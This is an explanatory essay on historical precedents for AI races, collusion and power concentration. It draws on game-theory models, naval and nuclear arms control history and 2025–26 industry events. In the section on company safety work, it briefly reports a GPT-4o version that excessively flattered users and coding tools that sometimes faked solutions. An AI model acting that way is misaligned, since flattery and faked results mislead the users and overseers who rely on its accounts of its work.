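# Historical precedents for AI-accelerated arms races, collusion and concentration of power

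## Four kinds of precedent and the reasoning behind them

No contest over highly capable AI has yet run its course, so people trying to predict how companies and governments will behave in one have to reason from other rivalries. Four kinds recur in their arguments: arms races between states, cartels among companies, struggles between factions within a state, and the capture of regulators by the industries they oversee. Some writers conclude from this history that AI developers will race recklessly, that competitors will collude, or that a small group will seize power, while others conclude from much the same history that rivals can hold each other to limits. Both groups use a few simple ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

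### The precedents and the comparison with AI

In an arms race, two or more rivals rapidly build up their military strength in response to each other. Before the First World War, Germany built a powerful navy, and Britain, which already had the strongest in the world, responded by building more battleships. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes how each side saw this. Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. The Germans knew that in any quarrel the British fleet could seize their colonies and trade. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis accepts that Germany did build its navy against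 Britain, so the case was not purely a misunderstanding.

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to fix prices, limit output or divide markets. In the early 1990s the American company Archer Daniels Midland and its Asian competitors met in secret to fix the price of lysine, an animal feed additive, and divide up sales, until an executive who was informing for the FBI exposed them. Companies can also reach high prices without any agreement if each expects the others to keep their prices high. This is called tacit collusion.

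A faction is an organised group within a state or institution that competes with others for control of it. When Stalin died in March 1953, the men around him claimed to govern the Soviet Union collectively. By the end of June, Nikita Khrushchev had persuaded the others to arrest Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the security police, and Beria was dead by the end of the year.

Regulatory capture is the steering of rules or regulators towards the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. From 1938, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. For more than three decades it admitted no new large "trunk" carriers, which benefited the existing ones.

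Scholars have developed the comparison with arms races most fully, usually through nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These scholars usually justify the comparison by arguing that both technologies have civilian and military uses, that both could harm whole societies, and that American competition with China resembles the Cold War. Most of them still avoid the label "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy. "Technology race", meaning a competition to reach a technical capability first, is a better fit.

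Cartels are relevant because pricing software might learn to keep prices high, and because a pact among AI developers to slow down would be an agreement among competitors. Factions matter because anyone seizing a state has so far needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and AI systems might do some of those people's work. Regulatory capture is a concern because the companies that build the most advanced systems know more about them than the officials who would regulate them, and officials may come to depend on the companies' advice.

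In late 2026, both states and companies are competing over AI. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, though it licenses some sales, and President Trump has said he opposes any global regulation of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two governments have also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but Lonergan (2026) says in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that this is not arms control because it has no means of verification or enforcement. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. It is continuing smaller-scale research until then, and its chief executive,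 Dario Amodei, wrote that only a law could secure wide compliance with safety rules, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

### The prisoner's dilemma

Amodei's point about compliance is an old one in game theory. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised the game now called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. To defect is to break an agreement or understanding for one's own gain while others keep to it. In the table, player A's payoff comes first in each cell.

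| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose that if B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, and if B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs. If both reason correctly, they therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This is a coordination failure, an outcome that all parties like less than another they could have reached by acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) explains that any payoffs in the same order produce the dilemma. Their exact sizes start to matter when the game repeats.

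| Setting | Cooperating | Defecting | Who could catch a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control | Staying within a limit | Building beyond it | The rival state, through inspectors or satellites |
| Cartel | Holding the high price | Undercutting in secret | Other members, from sales and prices |
| Factions | Sharing power | Moving against a partner | Rival factions and the armed forces |
| Regulation | Accepting impartial rules | Seeking favours from the regulator | Courts, legislators, journalists |

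Arms control and cartels fit the game closely, but regulation fits it only in part. Two companies may both gain from a regulator that the public trusts, and each would gain more if the regulator went easy on it alone, but if the regulator goes easy on both, the public stops trusting it. The airlines under the Civil Aeronautics Board, however, had no need to cheat one another. They gained together at the passengers' expense, which looks more like cooperation among the airlines. Whether regulatory capture counts as defection therefore depends on whether we treat the public as a party to the bargain.

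### When the game repeats

Rivals seldom meet only once. Suppose they play round after round and each follows what game theorists call the grim strategy: cooperate until the other side defects, then defect for good. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a party values the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Cooperation in every round is then worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

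A player who defects takes 5 now and 1 in every round afterwards:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating pays at least as well as defecting when 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) turns this into 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

At a discount factor of 0.6, lasting cooperation is worth 7.5 and defection 6.5. At 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.7, so the agreement breaks down. No milder punishment would sustain cooperation at a discount factor below 0.5, because permanent defection is the harshest response the game allows.

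The discount factor can also be read as the probability that there will be another round. Promises are therefore less reliable when both sides expect their rivalry to end soon, even if both are patient. If both know which round is the last, they defect in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect in it. Since they will defect then anyway, the threat of punishment can't deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

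The derivation also assumes that the victim finds out after a single round. If a cheat collects 5 for *k* rounds before discovery, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. The discount factor then has to reach 0.71 with two rounds of concealment and 0.84 with four. In this model, verification (checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement) works by shortening how long a cheat can go undetected. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, counts the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the factors that determine whether states cooperate.

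Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't make it likely. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at every discount factor, because neither can do better by changing course alone. How well a strategy does depends heavily on which other strategies it plays against. In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod had game theorists submit computer programs to play the repeated game against one another. The winner, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It won again in a second tournament, whose 63 entrants had all seen the results of the first. Its success has not held up especially well. Researchers staged new tournaments in 2004 and 2005, and tit for tat came fourteenth out of 50 in the one closest to Axelrod's design, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

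The formula also does not cover defection that leaves nobody able to punish it. Beria, for example, could not retaliate after his arrest. If a successful defector keeps getting 5 in every later round, defecting beats cooperating at any discount factor. A successful coup comes close to this, and so would a technological lead that rivals could never close. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether anyone could gain such a lead.

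### The stag hunt

Some rivalries may be stag hunts rather than prisoner's dilemmas. In the stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose each gets 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare, and 0 for hunting the stag alone. A hunter who trusts his partner to cooperate has no reason to cheat, because he would get 3 instead of 4. He would go after hares only if he doubted that his partner would cooperate.

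The doubt can still be enough to ruin the hunt. If *p* is the chance that the partner stays, hunting stag is worth 4*p* and hunting hare is worth 3, so the stag is better only when *p* is at least 0.75. Cooperation is harder in larger groups. In a party of five where everyone must stay, and where each hunter independently gives every other a 90 per cent chance of staying, the chance that all four others stay is about 66 per cent. This is below the 75 per cent needed, so all five hunt hares, although each would prefer the stag.

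Jervis argues that states are worse off than the hunters, partly because leaders cannot bind their successors to their promises. He thinks the fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. The payoff for being exploited, the 0 for cooperating alone, does not appear in the condition δ ≥ 0.5, because the derivation assumes that the other side starts out cooperating. Once a party doubts this, the size of the loss matters a great deal. Jervis's example is the American debate over whether to rush to develop the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could wait and see, because it had enough of a margin to survive if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. People who disagree about whether a country or company could safely come second in AI are having a similar argument.

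It is often hard to tell from the record which game the parties were playing. In a 1903 British army memorandum, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted. Nicholson concluded that, on balance, Britain should build. Jervis points out that he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. If each side preferred that outcome to building alone, the game was a stag hunt, and reassurance might have been enough to keep both from building. Otherwise, the prospect of punishment would have been needed as well.

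### Who gains when rivals cooperate

The payoff tables leave out the effects on everyone who is not a player. When two states keep to a limit on weapons, their neighbours and taxpayers generally benefit, whereas drivers pay more when two filling stations across the road from each other keep to a high price. In both agreements, though, the parties reason the same way, each passing up a quick gain because the other would notice and respond.

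This is why the same history can support both optimism and pessimism. A cartel that polices itself for ten years, with no court willing to enforce its terms, is bad for its customers. It is also some evidence that rivals can keep an agreement without a higher authority, as arms treaty negotiators would like to believe. Similarly, an agreement to develop AI more slowly might lower the risk to the public, but critics say it could consolidate the power of the largest laboratories while others are trying to catch up, as Allyn reported in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Pacts between factions can also protect citizens from one-man rule, or they can divide the spoils of a dictatorship among its generals.

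### Choosing and counting the cases

A reference class is the set of past cases to which one compares a new case, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. Competition between the United States and China over AI could be classed with great-power arms races, with technology races such as the one to the Moon, or with the spread of general-purpose technologies such as electricity. The base rate of war may differ between these classes, so a claim that such rivalries usually end badly can depend heavily on the choice of class.

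A narrow class of precedents contains closer matches to AI, but fewer of them. Several works in Hatz's review study the invention of the atomic bomb and the first attempts to control it. This happened only once, and a base rate from one case can only be 0 or 100 per cent. A wider class contains more cases, but some of them resemble AI less.

Selection bias is error that arises when the cases studied are not a fair sample of all cases. Suppose 100 cartels form, 50 fall apart within a year and leave no trace, and prosecutors later bring 20 of the survivors to court. A historian working from court records would find that every cartel outlasted its first year, when only half did. Court records could also make cartels look less durable than they are, if prosecutors never discover the best-disciplined ones. Similarly, historians are less likely to record a military build-up as an arms race if the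 two governments quietly abandoned it. Literature reviews can have the same bias. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks, so her conclusion that the nuclear comparison is useful rests largely on authors who already thought it worth making.

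## The view that rivalry pushes everyone into a dangerous race

Many people who study AI expect competition to make developers take risks that none of them would take alone. This can happen even if no developer is reckless. If one company tests a new system for six months and its competitor tests for six weeks, the careful company falls behind, and its managers may feel they have to test less next time. Governments in a security dilemma face a similar choice.

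### How its holders argue

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) gave an early and thorough version of the argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They write that "individually rational decisions can be collectively catastrophic". They imagine military leaders who think that automating their weapons carries a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, and that refusing carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Leaders who see the war as a struggle for survival may accept the risk of extinction.

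Whether leaders would automate depends on how much worse they think extinction is than defeat. If victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and extinction −E, and automating brings victory unless it brings extinction, then automating is worth 0.9 − 0.1E and refusing is worth 0.01. Automating therefore looks better as long as E is below 8.9. Leaders who expect defeat to destroy their country anyway would put E close to 0 and go ahead at almost any risk of extinction. Most people who would share the risk, including everyone in neutral countries, would put E far higher.

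Hendrycks and his co-authors cite industrial accidents as precedents for races between companies. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, designed the Pinto in 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out an updated airliner to compete with Airbus, and two crashes of that plane killed 346 people. These cases show that competition can lead companies to neglect safety, but they are a biased sample because both ended badly. Flying became much safer over decades in which Boeing and Airbus competed under regulators who could ground an aircraft. Hendrycks and his co-authors want safety regulation for AI too. They think a failure to stop AI races is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a disaster from which humanity could never recover.

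The historian Niall Ferguson reached a similar conclusion from the Cold War. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among about five American companies and one between the United States and China. He compares the companies to the Mafia families that fought over the narcotics trade in the 1950s and 1960s. He compares the race between the two states to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In 2026 Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and estimated that others would need six to 18 months to match it. Ferguson thinks that China has good reason to fear an American cyberattack while the United States has such a lead, and that it might act first, most likely by taking control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all of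 the most advanced chips.

The American nuclear monopoly ended without a preventive war, which weakens the analogy. Ferguson attributes the absence of war to the Truman administration's restraint, and sees much less restraint in Washington now. He wants the two governments to negotiate AI arms control and the companies to agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race leaves less time for research on controlling AI, draws money and people away from that research, and makes it harder for the United States and China to collaborate on it. Racing also encourages secrecy, so the public learns less about the risks. The argument depends on the claim that unsafe AI is quicker and easier to build than safe AI. If customers refused to buy unreliable systems, or if engineers needed safety techniques to make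 their systems work at all, a company would gain much less by skipping safety work.

### The Anglo-German naval race

The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a good test of this view because both governments published their budgets and building programmes. In 1898 Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the German navy office, persuaded parliament to pass a law providing for 19 battleships. A second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38. Tirpitz wanted a fleet that would be weaker than the Royal Navy but strong enough that Britain could defeat it only by losing too many ships to face its other rivals. He thought Britain would then treat Germany with more respect. Britain instead settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and concentrated more of its fleet in home waters.

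HMS *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906. It carried ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships usually had four, and its turbine engines made it faster. It made Britain's many older battleships much less valuable, so Germany could start only slightly behind in competing to build the new type. Germany amended its navy law in 1906 to pay for bigger ships, and again in 1908 to raise the number of large ships begun each year from three to four until 1911.

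In late 1908 the British Admiralty learned that German shipyards had received some contracts early and were gathering materials. It feared that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and possibly 21. The Admiralty asked for six new ships, and ministers who worried about the cost offered four. Newspapers and the Conservative opposition took up the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait", and Britain built eight. Germany had nine dreadnoughts in service in the spring of 1912. Tirpitz had placed a few contracts early but had no secret programme.

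The approximate budgets, in millions of pounds, were as follows.

| | 1900 | 1910 | 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British navy | 29 | 40 | 47 |
| German navy | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| German army | 34 | 41 | 88 |

German naval spending nearly tripled in ten years and then almost stopped growing, while the army's budget doubled in four years. Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905, and German leaders could not pay for both a naval race with Britain and a land race with Russia and France, so they put the army first. The army law of 1913 added well over 100,000 men, and the navy went back to starting work on two or three large ships a year. In February 1913 Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that he could accept a British lead of about 16 battleships to 10.

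The two governments never signed a naval agreement. The British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin for talks in 1912, but Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a continental war, and Britain refused. But relations between the two navies were calm enough in June 1914 that a British squadron was visiting the German fleet at Kiel when news came of Archduke Franz Ferdinand's assassination.

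The naval scare of 1909 supports the view that rivals race on worst-case guesses. Britain responded to what German shipyards could have built, because it would have been too late to respond once the ships were afloat. That view explains the end of the race less well. Germany slowed down without a treaty and without trusting Britain, because it needed the money elsewhere. AI developers could run short of money too. Ferguson counts investors' willingness to finance up to $9 trillion of spending over five years among the few remaining constraints on the AI race. The First World War began with a crisis in the Balkans, and whether arms races make war more likely in general is a statistical question.

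### Racing a rival who was barely running

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter he had prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that the discovery could lead to extremely powerful bombs. Szilard and other refugees from Europe feared that Germany already had a lead. Roosevelt approved a serious effort in October 1941. The resulting Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year.

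The German army started a nuclear research programme in 1939, but by June 1942 German officials had decided not to try to build a bomb. They expected it to take too many years to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The Americans did not know this. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near a weapon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project that winter, after hearing that the Germans had given up. Nearly all of his colleagues stayed, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

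The second error began with real Soviet successes. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. A month later a panel of experts, the Gaither committee, warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Intelligence agencies forecast several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in the 1960 election.

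Khrushchev was bluffing. In September 1961, using photographs from new spy satellites, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at RAND, later put the number of Soviet missiles at four, compared with about 40 American ones. Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, publicly disclosed the American lead on 21 October. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union began a large build-up in the mid-1960s.

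Neither episode was a race in the usual sense, since the American effort was far ahead of its rival's. Someone who expects a dangerous AI race can reply that this makes matters worse, because fear was enough to start a crash programme even without a serious competitor. But a country that races by mistake might stop if it had better information, while a country about to lose would not. In these cases, better information changed little because by the time the Americans learned how far behind their rival was, they had organisations, budgets and new reasons to continue.

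American intelligence also underestimated Soviet progress on the atomic bomb. It thought the first Soviet test would probably not happen until 1953, but the Soviets carried it out in August 1949. Always discounting reports of a rival's progress would have been a mistake in that case.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote down the simplest mathematical account of how two countries' arms could grow together. Let *x* and *y* be the two countries' levels of armament. Richardson supposed that they change over time according to two equations:

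dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, *k* measures how strongly the first country reacts to the other's arms, *a* measures how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back, and *g* measures its standing grievances, which would lead it to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* measure the same things for the second country.

Suppose that both countries start at 10 and that both grievance terms are 10. In the stable case the reaction terms are 0.5 and the cost terms 1. In the runaway case they are the other way round. Calculating in yearly steps gives each country's level of arms:

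| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 |
| Runaway | 10 | 25 | 47.5 | 81.25 |

The stable pair levels off at 20, where restraint from cost balances fear and grievance, while the runaway pair keeps arming. A pair runs away if the product of its reaction terms, *kl*, is larger than the product of its cost terms, *ab*. Grievances affect the level at which a stable pair settles, but they can't turn it into a runaway one. If grievances are negative, as they might be between countries on good terms, a runaway pair's outcome depends on where it starts. With both grievances set at −10, the runaway pair would disarm completely from any equal starting point below 20 and race from any above it.

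Richardson fitted his equations to the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913 and found that the yearly increase rose almost in a straight line with the total. But five years of budgets give only four increases, and many other curves would pass close to four points.

Richardson's runaway result depends on the assumption that each country reacts by a fixed rule and never looks ahead, bargains or changes course. He said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The German decision of 1912–13 does not fit the two-country version well, because Germany's leaders did stop to think about Russia, and the cost of competing with Britain began to matter more to them than it had in 1908.

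### Models of developers that cut safety

Richardson's countries differ only in how much they arm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the choice that matters most to people worried about AI, how much safety to give up for speed. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and picks a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and its *s* is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

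The result is easiest to derive when everyone knows everyone's skill. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in skill over the runner-up. If the leader picks safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up prefers to overtake when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ / e.

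So the leader sets its safety level no higher than Δ/*e*, its advantage divided by enmity, unless its advantage is so large that it can be completely safe and still win. With an advantage of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity rises to 1, that chance becomes 80 per cent. If enmity stays at 0.5 but the advantage grows to 0.5, the leader can be completely safe.

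More competitors raise the chance of disaster by narrowing the lead. If each team's skill is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). With enmity at 1, the average chance of disaster is about 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

These high figures come from assuming that the winner takes everything and that each step towards safety slows a team down. In the model, teams cannot share safety techniques, and customers do not punish an unsafe product. Relaxing any of these assumptions lowers the danger.

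Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that danger increases when teams know more about one another. A team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much safety it has to give up to get in front. This result depends on the rule that the team with the highest score always wins. If a small lead makes victory only a little more likely, publishing everyone's capabilities can reduce the danger, because rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart. The missile gap is closer to this second case, although the Americans learned how far apart the two sides were too late for it to make much difference.

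*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safer. In the model, the state that is behind often holds back. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the lagging state is not very capable, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. It may stop holding back if hostility is extreme and it is capable. The result depends on each state bearing some of the harm when the other has an accident, which gives a state with little to gain from rushing a reason to wait. In both models, a close race between bitter rivals is the worst case, and a clear lead or milder hostility can make a race fairly safe.

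### Races that people have played

Real people may not behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round, and those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their general appetite for risk did not fully explain this. In the model by Stafford and his co-authors, the weaker player would often have waited, so the experiment is some evidence that people give in to the pressure sooner than the theory predicts. However, the game was simplified, and participants did not have to live through any disaster they caused.

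Role-playing games are richer but much less controlled. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. A session usually had eight to 12 players in teams of two or three. The teams played the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent, and competed to develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

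When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent a lot of time telling governments that safety was important, but often neglected it in their own work until the end. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader, usually by hacking, to stop it from finishing. A few games ended in nuclear war.

Only a few groups agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When they did, the organiser privately asked each party whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put more work into verification. Usually at least one well-resourced team cheated. The games that went well nearly always involved cooperation between competitors. Even then, players typically had to roll dice to find out whether the finished AI was safe.

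These games are weak evidence of how often real races would go wrong. The designers built the game so that companies pull ahead unless governments act early, and they gave teams powers to spy and attack. The paper reports the recollections of three people who helped design the game, ran the sessions and co-wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worried about AI. The games do show that well-informed people, given these incentives and an afternoon, easily followed the reasoning behind a race but struggled to write a reliable agreement.

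### Safety work at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Evidence from real companies is more relevant, though still thin. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that companies are already cutting corners. The system cards he looked at, in which companies describe how they tested a new model, generally reported between a few days and a few weeks of testing by outsiders. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months.

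Companies may have become better at testing. Brundage accepts that this explains part of the change, but says that companies with better testing would also have fixed more of the known problems before release. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and users of several companies' coding tools found that the tools sometimes faked solutions. This reply is suggestive at best, because we cannot tell from a few faulty releases whether faults had become more common, and the time given to outside testers is only part of a company's safety work.

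Brundage also points to the companies' written policies, in which the companies themselves acknowledged the pressure. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said that they might relax their safeguards if other developers did so. One careless developer could therefore lead all three to loosen their safeguards. But such policies need not lower standards, because the threat of retaliation can deter developers from relaxing their safeguards first, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

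Sarah Kreps disagrees with Brundage about speed. She thinks the most dangerous period comes before highly capable AI arrives, when states know that it is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. Shortening that period would, in her view, leave less time for miscalculation. The missile gap gives her argument some support, since belief in it lasted as long as the Americans were guessing how many missiles the Soviets had. But she wants speed combined with openness about computing power and hardware, which a race gives each side reasons to hide.

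The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic initially withheld Mythos from the public and gave access to more than 50 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could look for weaknesses in their software. OpenAI then offered GPT-5.5 first to organisations that defend critical computer systems. It thus responded to Anthropic's caution with some caution of its own, which is surprising if the companies are simply racing. Ferguson, however, regards Anthropic's programme as a threat to its rivals, a way of showing major customers how powerful its model was.

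Restricting who can use a model does not slow down work on the next one. Anthropic's training delay, announced in November, is stronger evidence against the view because the company gave up time. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, a leader that is far enough ahead can do this without losing the race. It is not clear that Anthropic was that far ahead. Ferguson thought in June that GPT-5.5 might already have matched Mythos, well before the six months that Anthropic had given as its lowest estimate for how long that would take.

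## The view that rivals can agree to hold back

A developer that slows down alone risks letting its rivals overtake it. Some people think rivals could instead agree on a limit and check that everyone keeps it. They cite treaties in which states that distrusted each other still limited their battleships, nuclear tests and missiles. But an attempt in 1946 failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should make the first concession, and after 1972 the Soviet Union secretly broke a ban on biological weapons for nearly two decades.

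### The Washington Naval Treaty

Britain and Germany never agreed on naval limits before 1914, but Britain agreed on them with four other countries soon after the war. By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning battleships they could hardly afford. The navy took nearly a third of the Japanese government's budget. On 12 November that year, Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 large American warships, some of them unfinished, and naming the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. The five countries signed a treaty limiting their navies about twelve weeks later.

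The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five countries also stopped building such ships for ten years. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but a new battleship would have been hard to hide. It took about three years to build, in a dockyard that foreign naval attachés could ask about, and governments had to find the money for it in their budgets.

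Every party saved money by keeping the limit. Britain also stayed equal to the United States, which could have outbuilt it, and Japan got a promise that the Americans and British would not fortify new bases in much of the western Pacific. Competition then moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number, and the main naval powers had to negotiate another treaty in 1930 to cover them. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers were heavier than the rules allowed, and foreign navies found a ship's weight harder to check than the number of ships.

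The limits on battleships lasted 14 years. Many Japanese officers had never accepted a smaller fleet than the American one, and as their influence grew, the government turned against the treaty. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, probably fewer than a dozen. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every uranium mine and every plant that could make material for bombs. American advisers had concluded that inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, since much of the equipment used for power stations could also be used for weapons. Under Baruch's plan the authority's staff could go anywhere, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a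 violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban and destroy their atomic weapons, and they would work out controls afterwards. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan and none voted against it. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

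Either order of steps left one side exposed in the meantime. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to open its territory and halt its research while the United States still had bombs and knew how to build them. Gromyko asked the United States to give up its monopoly in exchange for a promise nobody could check. Better drafting would probably not have solved this, because Stalin already had a large bomb project and wanted to close the gap. A system that froze research while he was behind had little to offer him.

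### The Partial Test Ban and the number of inspections

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, though no treaty required them to. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961, after preparing a large series of tests in secret, and the United States followed within weeks. By early 1963 the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and they were negotiating a ban on all tests.

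The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to check for underground tests. A test in the open air leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were based on political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not on seismology. Soviet leaders also had reason to worry that inspectors would spy.

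The four extra inspections a year would have mattered mainly if a cheat had to test repeatedly. For a rough calculation, suppose that the Soviet Union had 70 unexplained tremors a year and that inspectors chose among them at random. They would have a 4 per cent chance of detecting a single secret test with three inspections a year and a 10 per cent chance with seven. If a country ran ten tests, one a year, the chance of detecting at least one would be 35 per cent with three inspections and 65 per cent with seven. Real inspectors would have done better, because they would have chosen the most suspicious tremors.

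The treaty of August 1963 avoided the question by leaving out underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and each side watched the other with its own aircraft, instruments and satellites. Everyone gained from less fallout, and the nuclear powers hoped the ban would make it harder for other countries to develop the bomb. France and China refused to sign. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

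The treaty is still in force, and neither Washington nor Moscow has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since. It was also easy to comply with, because both countries could keep improving their weapons by testing underground, where they carried out more than a thousand further tests.

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

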